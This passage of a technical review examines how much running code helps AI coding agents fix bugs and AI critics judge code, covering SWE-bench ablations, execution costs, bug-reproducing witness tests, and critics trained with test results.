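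They are not evidence that it makes no difference, either. If *b* pairs were solved only with execution, *c* only without, and there are *n* pairs in total, the estimated benefit and its standard error are:

d = (b − c)/n = (29 − 24)/600 = 0.83 points

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(53 − 25/600)/600 = 1.21 points

The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about −1.5 to +3.2 points. At the top of this range, execution would lead to 32 more fixes per 1,000 problems, almost 7% more than without it. For the commercial agents alone, the same calculation gives −1.7 to +4.2 points. Both intervals could be somewhat too narrow, because the formula is for independent pairs and the agents worked on the same problems.

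Lin and colleagues also tested for equivalence, defined as a difference of less than 5 points. Only one of the six combinations of agent and subset passed, because 100 problems are too few for a precise estimate. However, the pooled interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a large average benefit on these problems is unlikely.

The near-even split also doesn't confirm the researchers' suggestion that execution helped and hurt about equally often. A language model may write a different patch each time, so two attempts would sometimes disagree even under identical conditions. Because each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, some or all of the 53 changes could be this kind of variation. Only repeated attempts could separate it from real effects.

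The gap was slightly larger when the block was stricter. In an additional run, the researchers configured Claude Code to refuse commands that execute tests. It solved 63 of the 100 Verified problems, compared with 67 when execution was unlimited. On the 84 Verified problems where it hadn't tried to run tests under the original block, the gap was 4.8 points. Both gaps could be due to chance, and both are measured against the same set of unrestricted attempts.

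### The cost of execution

Test output takes up tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and the agent has to wait for each run. The table gives averages per problem.

| Agent and subset | Tokens, no execution | Tokens, unlimited | Minutes, no execution | Minutes, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 69,000 | 158,000 | 8.9 | 17.1 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 63,000 | 167,000 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
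| Codex, Lite | 409,000 | 473,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Codex, Verified | 539,000 | 544,000 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 196,000 | 266,000 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 109,000 | 337,000 | 6.7 | 20.5 |

Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long when it couldn't run code. Codex saved much less, partly because it ran fewer tests to begin with (about 3 per problem, compared with 9 for Claude Code) and already used many tokens for other work.

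With unlimited execution, Claude Code used about 19 million more tokens, ran for 32 more hours, and solved four more problems over the set of 200. If the gain in solved problems is real, each additional fix took nearly 5 million extra tokens and eight extra hours.

These figures leave out the work of making a project runnable. An agent needs the right version of the language and every dependency, and Lin and colleagues point out that a company must maintain such an environment for each repository and release. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off in software that scores patches, where methods that don't run the code avoid the set-up, but they can be less reliable and their scores may depend on a patch's style.

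### Why execution changed so little

Agents might run code to find the bug. Lin and colleagues checked how often an agent edited at least one file that the original fix had changed. On problems that Claude Code or Codex solved both with and without execution, the rate was above 95% in both conditions, which is expected because a successful patch usually has to change the right file. The problems that an agent failed in both conditions are more informative. On these, Claude Code edited a correct file 84.5% of the time without execution and 85.7% with it, and Codex did so 89.1% and 90.9% of the time. The agents could usually find the right file from the issue and the code, without running anything.

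An agent that finds the right file still has to find the faulty lines. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which coding agents found the right files consistently more often than the right lines. Running the code might help more with finding lines than files, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how well agents found lines.

Before its first edit, Claude Code often ran code to reproduce the bug, but only about half of these runs returned a location, such as a file path or line number. Most of the others hit environment errors or printed something uninformative.

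The commercial agents also revised their patches less than is usually assumed of agents that can run tests repeatedly. Claude Code made a single edit in 66% of its attempts without execution and 54% with it. For Codex, the figures were 58% without execution and 60.5% with it. Test output can't improve a patch that the agent never revises, although the agent may have stopped because a test passed.

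### Passing one's own checks and failing the official tests

An agent that tests its patch and decides it is finished has in effect judged its own code using execution feedback. Lin and colleagues examined these judgments on problems where an agent's patches failed the official tests both with and without execution. With unlimited execution, Claude Code ran tests after its first edit on 80 of these problems, and at least one test run passed on 65 (81%). Codex did so on 52, and at least one test run passed on all 52.

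A passing run during an attempt doesn't mean that the final patch passed all the agent's checks. The counts are also uncertain, because this analysis lists 84 problems that Claude Code failed both with and without code execution and 55 for Codex, while the paired comparison lists 58 and 48. Still, a passing run was clearly weak evidence that a patch was correct.

A project's existing tests could pass while the bug is still there, because the tests that expose it were usually added with the original fix. The agent can write a new test, but if its expected output is wrong, a faulty patch may pass. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that warns agents about the most common cause, which is copying the expected output from what the current code returns. With the faulty median function, this would produce a test that expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5. The prompt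 tells the agent to work out the correct result from the issue before looking at what the patch returns.

This kind of preparation has helped in some experiments. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) tested an agent called DeskCheck on part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The share of problems it solved rose from 61% to 68% when it also had to reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests. Every version of the agent wrote and ran tests, so the improvement came from planning what to check.

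Agents often run code without checking it against any expected result. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined the test files that five models wrote while working on SWE-bench Verified. All five wrote more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail if a condition doesn't hold. On problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such print statements and 5 assertions.

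OpenCode failed differently, as most of its runs provided no usable evidence about the patch. It failed 172 problems both with and without code execution. It ran tests after editing on 90 of them, and at least one test passed on only 10 of those. About 19% of its runs on these problems reported a failed test, and roughly 72% gave no test result.

### Remembered fixes and small bugs

The models may have seen some of these bugs and their fixes in training, which would make execution less useful. Lin and colleagues checked whether each agent wrote the same patch in both conditions, as it might if it had memorised the fix. The two patches were identical for 24% of the problems with Claude Code, 1% with Codex and 14% with OpenCode.

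This makes word-for-word recitation an unlikely explanation for most of the results, but a model could remember which function to change and write the fix differently each time. Comparing the patches with the original fixes would have been a more direct check.

The researchers also argue that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared. But Verified is a selection from SWE-bench, which dates from October 2023 and draws on older public pull requests, so the model could have seen those pull requests. The model also solved only 10% of the problems, so its results are weak evidence of how much a stronger model needs execution.

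Newer systems can solve almost all of this benchmark. As of 1 September, Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard with 97.0%. A tool could add at most 3 points to that score, so repeating the experiment with the best current models would need a harder test.

Most of the bugs were also small. Of the 100 Verified problems, 62 had an original fix that was one continuous block of changes, and only 13 had four or more blocks. Claude Code's results suggested that execution was less useful for complicated bugs, although one might expect the opposite. It solved 6 of the 13 most complicated problems without execution and 3 with it. Of the other 87, it solved 58 without execution and 64 with it.

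Lin and colleagues say this difference of three problems refutes the idea that execution becomes more useful as bugs get more complex, but the difference is too small to show that. They also suggest that test output may distract a model from a fix that spans several places, which is plausible but untested.

A smaller concern is that the agents still had an interpreter. An agent could copy a self-contained function, such as the median example, into it and try a few inputs, but this would rarely work for code that depends on the rest of a large project. The experiment therefore measures the value of running the project itself, and a complete ban on execution might hurt repair more.

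### Related experiments and a harder task

Two other repair experiments also found small differences. Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage or discourage writing new test files, then compared the results with public records of the same models on all 500 Verified problems.

| Model | Change in the prompt | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
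| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in problems solved was statistically significant. The two models told not to write tests solved 22 fewer problems out of 1,000. The calculation used above gives a 95% interval from 5.0 points worse to 0.6 points better, so these results are also consistent with a modest benefit from testing. They don't show what happens without execution, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests. Some of the public records also came from a different version of the agent software.

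GPT-5.2's total stayed the same even though the outcome changed on 54 problems, 27 in each direction. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 53 changes in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

In a much smaller experiment, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) disabled the programs that run a repository's tests. One small coding agent solved 19 of 30 problems without these programs and 17 with them, and another solved 17 either way.

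Execution made a far larger difference in a harder task. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing checkers, rules that make a static analyser report a particular kind of security flaw. Its 300 tasks come from known vulnerabilities. When the researchers hid execution feedback from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its success rate fell from 39.7% to 13.3%. They caution that other conditions also differed between the runs, so hiding the feedback may not explain the whole drop.

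Without execution feedback, the share of checkers that compiled fell from 93% to 67%, and the share that correctly distinguished the vulnerable program from its fixed version fell from 91% to 42%. An agent writing a checker has both versions of the program, so it can run the checker on each and see whether the warning disappears after the fix. SWE-bench agents have to work out for themselves what a correct patch should return, which may be why they learned less from running their code.

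No known study has repeated Lin and colleagues' comparison on harder repair problems. The difference between the two tasks could also come from the agents' unfamiliarity with static analysers.

### What repair can show about critique

An agent can write a correct patch without judging it, so a repair score is an indirect measure of critique. If a model fixes a bug at the first attempt, a critic can't improve the score, with or without tools. A direct test would be to show a critic both correct and incorrect patches and count its false alarms and missed bugs, with and without execution. The patches that passed the agents' own checks but failed the official tests would be good ones to include.

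*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) covers the half of this test in which models cannot run code. Models read patches and judged whether each was equivalent to the original fix, and the researchers compared these judgments with the results of running the tests. Models that answered in a single request, without exploring the repository, were right 80–87% of the time. But they could see both the original fix and the new tests, which a critic reviewing new code would not have. When models that could explore the repository made errors, they had sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it through.

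## Bug reports backed by a run that shows the bug

A critic, unlike a repair agent, has to make a claim. A reader can ask it to support that claim with a witness, something the reader can run to see the bug.

Under this demand, a critic that claimed the median function runs past the end of even-length lists would have to find a list that makes the function crash. No such list exists, so the critic would drop the report, while the accurate critique would remain.

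### What makes a witness valid

A script can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the reported bug, so a failure alone isn't enough. A valid witness normally meets three conditions:

1. It runs, and it runs the project's own code. A script that copies some suspicious lines into a new file and breaks the copy shows little about the project.
2. It triggers the fault in the report. If the report is about lists of even length, a crash on an empty list doesn't support it, and neither does a missing import in the script.
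3. It stops failing once somebody fixes the bug. A test that expects 3.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] fails on the faulty median function, but it also fails on the repaired one.

The third condition is a good check on the expected result, but it requires a correct version of the program. Benchmark builders have one because they know the fix or inserted the bug themselves, but a critic reviewing new code usually doesn't.

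Failing to find an input that triggers a bug doesn't prove that the code is correct. A critic that tested the median function only on lists of odd length, or on lists such as [1, 2, 2, 3] whose two middle values are equal, would see no failure.

### REFUTE: inputs that break wrong solutions

REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models find such inputs. It gives a model a contest problem and a wrong solution, and the model must write a program that generates an input on which the solution fails. The benchmark's software checks that the input follows the problem's rules, then compares the wrong solution's output with a correct one's.

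In one example, the program has to fill a bag that holds 9 kg with the most valuable items. The wrong solution always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. A model can expose the bug with a test that has one item worth $8 that weighs 7 kg and three items worth $3 each that weigh 3 kg each. The wrong solution takes the $8 item and has no room for another, but the three small items fit together and are worth $9.

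The table's second column gives the estimated percentage of the problems that the model could solve from scratch, and the other columns give the percentage of wrong solutions it broke.

| Model | Could solve | Single prompt | Agent that can run code | Prompt with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 48.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

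The stronger models could solve far more problems than they could find counterexamples for. Running code made little difference. Of the six models in the full comparison, three did better as agents and three did worse, all by less than 3 points.

Showing a model the correct solution didn't help much either. But when DeepSeek V3 used a random search for inputs, its success rate rose from 4.0% without the correct solution to 15.1% with it. The search could probably compare the solution's outputs with those of the program being tested on many inputs, which is hard to do by reading.

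Newer models have done much better on a similar task. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports success rates of 64.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% for GPT-5-Mini and 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash at breaking contest solutions. Its programs and procedure differed from REFUTE's, so the higher rates don't measure progress on REFUTE, for which no later scores are known.

### WitnessGym: proving a bug in a real project

A critic of a larger project has to set up the right objects and call the right functions before its input can matter. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, built 1,300 test cases of this kind from six Java projects. They started from the projects' existing tests:

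1. The software runs a test and records which of the project's functions it reaches.
2. A coding agent inserts a bug into that part of the code. The ten types of bug come from examples for CodeQL, a static analyser.
3. The software reruns the test. It keeps the case only if the test passes on the original code and fails on the altered code.
4. The agent rewrites the code around the bug 1, 3, 5 or 10 times, for instance by adding helper functions. The software checks after each rewrite that the test still fails.
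5. The researchers remove the test's contents before they evaluate other agents on the case.

In one case, the agent reversed a check for an empty parameter table, so looking up an existing parameter returned nothing. A witness could store a parameter, look it up and assert that the right value comes back. More than half of the cases (688) involve a reversed or weakened condition like this one, so the overall scores depend heavily on one type of bug.

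#### How the software checks a witness

The agent being tested receives the project, a description of the type of bug and its location. It has three attempts to write a test that exposes the bug, and it may not change the project's own code. The software then runs the test. An attempt succeeds if the test compiles and fails because of the inserted bug, not because of a problem in the test setup.

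Qi and colleagues checked their own tests on the original code, but they don't describe doing the same for the agents' tests. Without that step, a test with a wrong expected value could count as a success, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

The table gives the percentage of successes on 900 of the cases.

| Agent and model | Without execution context | With execution context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
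| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 47.9 |
| OpenCode, GLM-4.7 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| OpenHands, Devstral 2 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 17.1 | 19.3 | 18.2 |

Every case contains a real bug, so these scores don't measure false alarms. Even the best agent, told where each bug was and what type it was, failed to expose almost a third of them, so a team that discarded every report without a witness would have missed those bugs.

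#### Why the execution context added so little

The agents could run code in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of running code. The execution context was a summary of the 1 to 150 project functions that the original test had reached. It left out the test and its expected results.

This information raised success rates by only 2.2 to 4.7 points. It can help an agent find a route to the bug, but the agent already knows where the bug is. The agent still has to choose an input, put the program into the right state and write a check that fails. In the lookup example, knowing that the test called the lookup function doesn't reveal which parameters to store first.

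Bugs that involved more of the program were harder to expose. On 400 cases with a reversed or weakened condition, GPT-5.4, given the execution context, exposed the bug 80% of the time when the original test reached at most 40 functions and 52% of the time when it reached more than 120.

### AnyPoC: filtering reports by reproducing them

In practice, many of the reports that reach a filter are false. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, describe a system that tries to reproduce each report before a person reads it:

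1. One agent compares the report's claims with the code and the documentation, and rejects reports that are clearly wrong.
2. A second agent writes a witness, runs it and saves the output. It can give up if it thinks the report is false or the bug is impossible to reproduce.
3. A third agent decides what the run should show if the bug is real. It then reruns the witness in a fresh workspace, without access to the second agent's reasoning. It also rejects witnesses that depend on an unrealistic setup.

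The researchers compared this system with ordinary coding agents on 96 true reports and 96 false ones, and checked the witnesses by hand. The first three columns of numbers cover the true reports and the last two cover the false ones.

| System | Valid witness | Invalid witness | True report rejected | False report rejected | False report passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 | 92 |
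| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 | 14 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 | 82 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 | 4 |

The ordinary agents claimed to have a witness for 85–96% of the false reports. Asking for a witness therefore does little to reduce false alarms unless something checks the witness. AnyPoC rejected most of the false reports, but it also rejected about 30% of the true ones.

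AnyPoC did much of its filtering before it tried to reproduce any bug. Of the false reports that the system rejected, the first agent caught an average of 72%, the second 21% and the third 7%. One report claimed that a call in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code, had undefined behaviour. The first agent correctly rejected it after comparing two versions of the Rust documentation and finding that the rules had changed.

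The test also favoured AnyPoC, because half of the false reports were ones it had already rejected in an earlier run, and half of the true ones came from the same bug-finding campaign. The rest came from people who had reported bugs to the projects. On those, AnyPoC still rejected 40 or 47 of the 48 false reports, depending on the version. But the version built on Codex produced valid witnesses for only 26 of the 48 true reports, compared with 24 for Codex alone.

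#### From 2,700 reports to 108 confirmed bugs

Zhao and colleagues then looked for new bugs in 12 large projects, including Firefox, LLVM and SQLite. A simple AI reporter produced about 2,700 candidate reports. AnyPoC filtered these, and three of the researchers reviewed the results and identified 121 new bugs, about 4.5% of the candidates. Developers confirmed 108 of these and fixed 92. The other 13 were still awaiting a decision.

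The 89% confirmation rate doesn't measure the filter's precision, because people made the final selection. The researchers don't report how many candidates passed the automatic filter, but their earlier figures allow a rough estimate. At one point in the campaign, 48 of 1,214 reports were true. If AnyPoC had the same error rates on those reports as in the test, it would pass about 34 true reports and 170 false ones with Claude Code, a precision of 17%. With Codex, it would pass about 32 true and 49 false, a precision of 39%.

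Either would greatly improve on the original precision of 4%, although people would still have to reject more reports than they kept. An ordinary Claude Code agent would accept nearly every report and leave precision at 4%.

### Real failures that are not bugs

A run can reproduce the reported behaviour even when that behaviour is not a bug. Developers told Zhao and colleagues that the behaviour in two of their reports was intentional, though the developers improved the documentation in response.

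This problem often arises with property-based tests. These tests check a general rule on many generated inputs, so they don't need an exact expected value for each one. For example, reversing the sign of every number in a list should reverse the sign of its median. The faulty median function breaks this rule because it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. Python's median_high function also breaks the rule, but does so by design.

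Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent write property-based tests for 100 Python packages, which produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had rated highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, but only 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

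They reported five bugs to the maintainers, who merged fixes for three. Another report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had tested whether the date is always a Sunday and found years in which it wasn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can return dates in a different calendar.

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), a language model discarded suspected false alarms before the researchers reported any bugs. Of 136 reports not known to be duplicates, maintainers confirmed 65 as new bugs and had fixed 23 of those. More could be real, since maintainers had not yet answered some reports.

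Comparing two versions of a program doesn't remove the problem if neither is known to be right. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests that pass on the old version of the company's code and fail after a proposed change. Such a test shows that the program's behaviour changed, but the change may have been intentional. If somebody corrected the median function, a test that expected 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] would pass before the correction and fail after it.

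Becker and colleagues filtered the test failures with rules, language models and human review, then contacted engineers about 41 of them. The engineers confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. The researchers described the change in behaviour and asked whether it was expected, so the engineers didn't have to read the test. The engineers could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes, so the low precision took up little of their time.

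## Critics trained with execution results

Developers can use execution results to train a critic as well as to support its individual reports. A critic that runs code while judging can report that the median function returned 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], and a reader can repeat the run. A critic that only learned from execution results has to predict that output from the program's text. Its prediction may be good, because training on many earlier runs has corrected its mistakes, but there is no run behind the prediction for a reader to repeat.

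Most of the critics in this section learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

A common version compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward R gets the credit A = (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a credit of 1.7. If three in four succeed, each successful attempt gets 0.6. When all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

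### TIR-Judge: learning when to run code

Findeis and colleagues tested judges that used tools without being trained to do so. TIR-Judge, from the October 2025 paper *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, learned through reinforcement learning to use a Python interpreter. It reasons, writes a short program, reads the output, and continues reasoning. It can run up to three programs before it gives a score or chooses an answer.

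In one example, the request was for a letter entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, and found that the second wasn't entirely in capitals. It correctly chose the first. The untrained model, working from the text, counted 23 and 20 and chose the second.

The reward has three parts:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × I)

The judge receives a reward of 1 if it makes the right choice and meets both a format condition and a tool condition. It receives 0.1 if it makes the right choice but fails either condition, and 0 if it makes the wrong choice. The format condition covers how the judge marks its code and its verdict. The tool condition requires the judge to run no more than three programs, all without errors.

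On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the judge meets the format condition only if it runs no code. The researchers added this rule to discourage unnecessary tool calls. Running code can verify a letter count, for example, but not whether a refusal was appropriate.

The tool condition could penalize a judge for gathering useful evidence about code. If the judge runs a faulty program and it crashes, the crash is evidence of the fault, but the judge may lose most of its reward unless its own code catches the error.

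The researchers trained two versions on about 26,000 sets of answers. One was first trained on examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model. The other alternated between reinforcement learning and training on its own successful attempts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which judges based on Qwen3-8B chose the better answer.

| Benchmark | Text only, untrained | Interpreter, untrained | Trained, Gemini's examples | Trained, own attempts |
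|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8 | 54.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| Programs for MBPP+ tasks | 57.8 | 54.3 | 63.2 | 68.8 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 86.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 |

Giving the untrained model an interpreter made it worse on both sets of programs. After training, the model with the interpreter did better than the text-only model on every benchmark, with the largest gain on instructions that a short program can check.

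The trained judges differ from the text-only model in both training and tools, so the researchers isolated the effect of the tools by repeating the training on the same data with code execution disabled. The version with execution was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following tasks, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. The interpreter therefore contributed to the gain, although a larger text-only judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench, more than either version of TIR-Judge.

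TIR-Judge also helped choose among candidate programs on BigCodeBench. Three models each attempted 1,139 tasks. Programs taken without a judge, one per task, solved 32% of the tasks. Those chosen by a text-only judge of similar size solved 39%, and those chosen by TIR-Judge solved 43%.

### A critic rewarded for useful advice

Critics that learn from test results but don't run code themselves came before TIR-Judge. The critic in *CodeRL* (2022) learned to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass, but this prediction doesn't tell a programmer what to change.

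In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic in two stages, using contest problems with tests. In the first stage, software ran each program and gave the critic a hint based on the result, such as the exact error message. The critic then learned to write similar critiques without the hints. In the second stage, they rewarded the critic when its advice led to a working program.

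The second stage used reinforcement learning:

1. A coding model writes a program.
2. The critic writes several critiques of it, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
3. The coding model revises the program once for each critique.
4. The software runs the revised programs. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

The coding model stays fixed, so only the critic improves. After training, the critic works from the text alone.

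The critic and the coding model were both based on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The table shows their results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, as percentages of the problems.

| Feedback | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test output | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic with test output | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
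| Critic after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Critic after both stages, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

In one round, the trained critic without tests did as well as the untrained critic that could read test output. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 3.4 points over the first stage. About two thirds of this gain came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest from repairing more faulty ones.

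The critic's verdicts hardly improved in the second stage. Their F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage but only to 69.1 in the second. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the critic's advice much more than its ability to detect faults.

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with two probabilities. If a share p of programs is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

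p′ = p × p_cc + (1 − p) × p_cw

where p_cc is the chance that a correct program stays correct and p_cw is the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. The first round implies values of about 0.89 and 0.051. If these had stayed the same, three rounds would have solved 17.8% of the problems. The actual figure was 15.15%, probably because the easiest repairs came first.

The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with. On CodeContests, its critiques raised GPT-4o's score by up to 23.5% in relative terms.

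A critic can also learn to give useful advice without rewards from tests. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to imitate Claude Opus 4.6, then to prefer critiques that a model had judged correct and clear. The critics read a coding agent's progress every few steps and suggested what to do next. They raised the scores of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. The critics could read the results of code the agents ran, but the researchers didn't filter the training critiques by whether the agent had solved the task.

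### ExecuCritic: training the critic and the coder together

A model can also learn to judge code as part of learning to write it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that a model trained on both tasks scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points higher than one trained only to write code. A model trained only on critiques scored lower than either.

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a coder and a separate critic on the same programs. For each problem, the coder writes eight programs and the software runs them all. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and estimates its chance of passing. It learns from the test results to predict which programs pass, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure. The paper is a September 2026 preprint, and no independent replication is known.

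The coder learns from both the test results and the critic's scores, using this formula:

Credit = A + α × ρ × S

A is the ordinary credit from the tests. S is the critic's score for the program, standardised within the group in the same way. The weight α is fixed at 0.5, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results. ρ is close to 1 when the critic ranks passing programs above failing ones, and near 0 when its scores are unrelated to the results. If the critic ranks failing programs above passing ones, ρ is negative and the formula reverses the critic's ranking.

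This invented example has four programs instead of eight, and ρ is 0.89.

| Program | Test result | Critic's score | Credit from tests | Combined credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.28 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.57 |

Programs 1 and 2 get the same test results, but the critic scores program 1 higher. This helps only if there is a good reason for the higher score, which ρ doesn't measure.

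Cao and He designed the method partly because ordinary training gives every token in a long program the same credit, even when a single condition caused the failure. But their formula also gives each program only one number, which doesn't show which line was wrong. If all eight programs fail, the correlation is undefined, so the formula offers no clear help on the hardest problems.

After training, the coder writes eight programs, the critic ranks them, and the software runs only the top three. If all three fail, the coder gets the critique of the best one and tries again, for up to three rounds.

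With Qwen3-8B, the average score over six benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for a single coder trained on test results alone. On the GitHub issues of SWE-bench Lite, the score rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. On repository tasks, the number of sandbox runs (executions of the code in an isolated environment) per solved task fell from 18.6 to 10.7.

The extra rounds account for some of the gain, since the average was 46.9% with only one round. Removing the critic's scores from the coder's training lowered the average to 45.2%, so most of the gain depended on those scores. But Cao and He define execution as running the hidden tests, and describe no other tests for the rounds after training. If those rounds used the tests that decide the final score, the results would be higher than a programmer without access to those tests could expect.

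The paper also gives the same three figures for how well three critics predict whether programs pass and for how well they identify trustworthy tests. At least one set is probably mislabelled.

### Predicting results instead of running code

Running code can be slow, and some programs are difficult to set up. Two projects from 2026 tested how much a model can do by prediction alone.

#### Aletheia: choosing the correct program

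Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to find the one correct program among two to five candidates. The candidates were solutions to contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. The models could not run any code, but the researchers had run the candidates in advance and rewarded the models for choosing the one that passed every test.

In the training data, every wrong program failed at least half of its tests. The evaluation also included programs written by stronger models, wrong programs that passed most of their tests, and programs with changes meant to mislead the judge. Guessing would score about 32%.

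| Test set | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, same kind of programs | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
| Programs by stronger models | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| Misleading changes | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |

Execution would score 100% on every set, because the test results define the right answer. The largest model came fairly close to that when the wrong programs had obvious faults, but it chose wrongly a third of the time when the wrong programs were nearly right.

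The largest model also scored higher on the first set when training allowed longer reasoning, with 88.0% at a limit of about 16,000 tokens and 73.2% at about 4,000.

Like comparing two programs, this task is easier than ordinary review because exactly one candidate is always correct. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also did not use their models to train a coder, the models' main intended purpose, because they considered that experiment too expensive to repeat for every version.

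#### Simulating a program's output

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained a model to predict what its own programs would print. They recorded the steps of real programs and had another model explain the records in plain English. They trained their model on about 80 million of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for predicting the right output.

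The trained model uses its predictions in a loop:

1. It writes a program.
2. It predicts the program's output for each public test in the problem description, without access to the expected output.
3. It compares its predictions with the expected outputs, then submits the program or writes a new one.

The model can write up to ten versions. The public tests are oracle tests, so the prediction replaces only the run.

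The table gives the percentage of problems solved by versions of CWM, an open model from Meta. DMC consists of problems from CodeContests, and LCB-IO is part of LiveCodeBench.

| Benchmark | No feedback | Predicted outputs | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | 60.8 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| LCB-IO | 61.0 | 62.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted outputs gave about half the gain of real ones. Part of both gains may come from training on output prediction, which the version without feedback did not have.

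Without the training, the loop lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 10.6 points on DMC and 20.1 points on LCB-IO. Maimon and colleagues found that the untrained models struggled to predict outputs and ignored the feedback.

Even after training, the model correctly predicted the output of its own programs only 80.2% of the time on DMC and 86.5% on LCB-IO. On DMC, the loop repaired 10.4% of the model's first programs and broke 5.0%.

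The model has particular trouble with calculations such as multiplying large numbers, which an interpreter does easily. The experiments also covered only single-file contest programs, not whole repositories.

### When the tests are wrong

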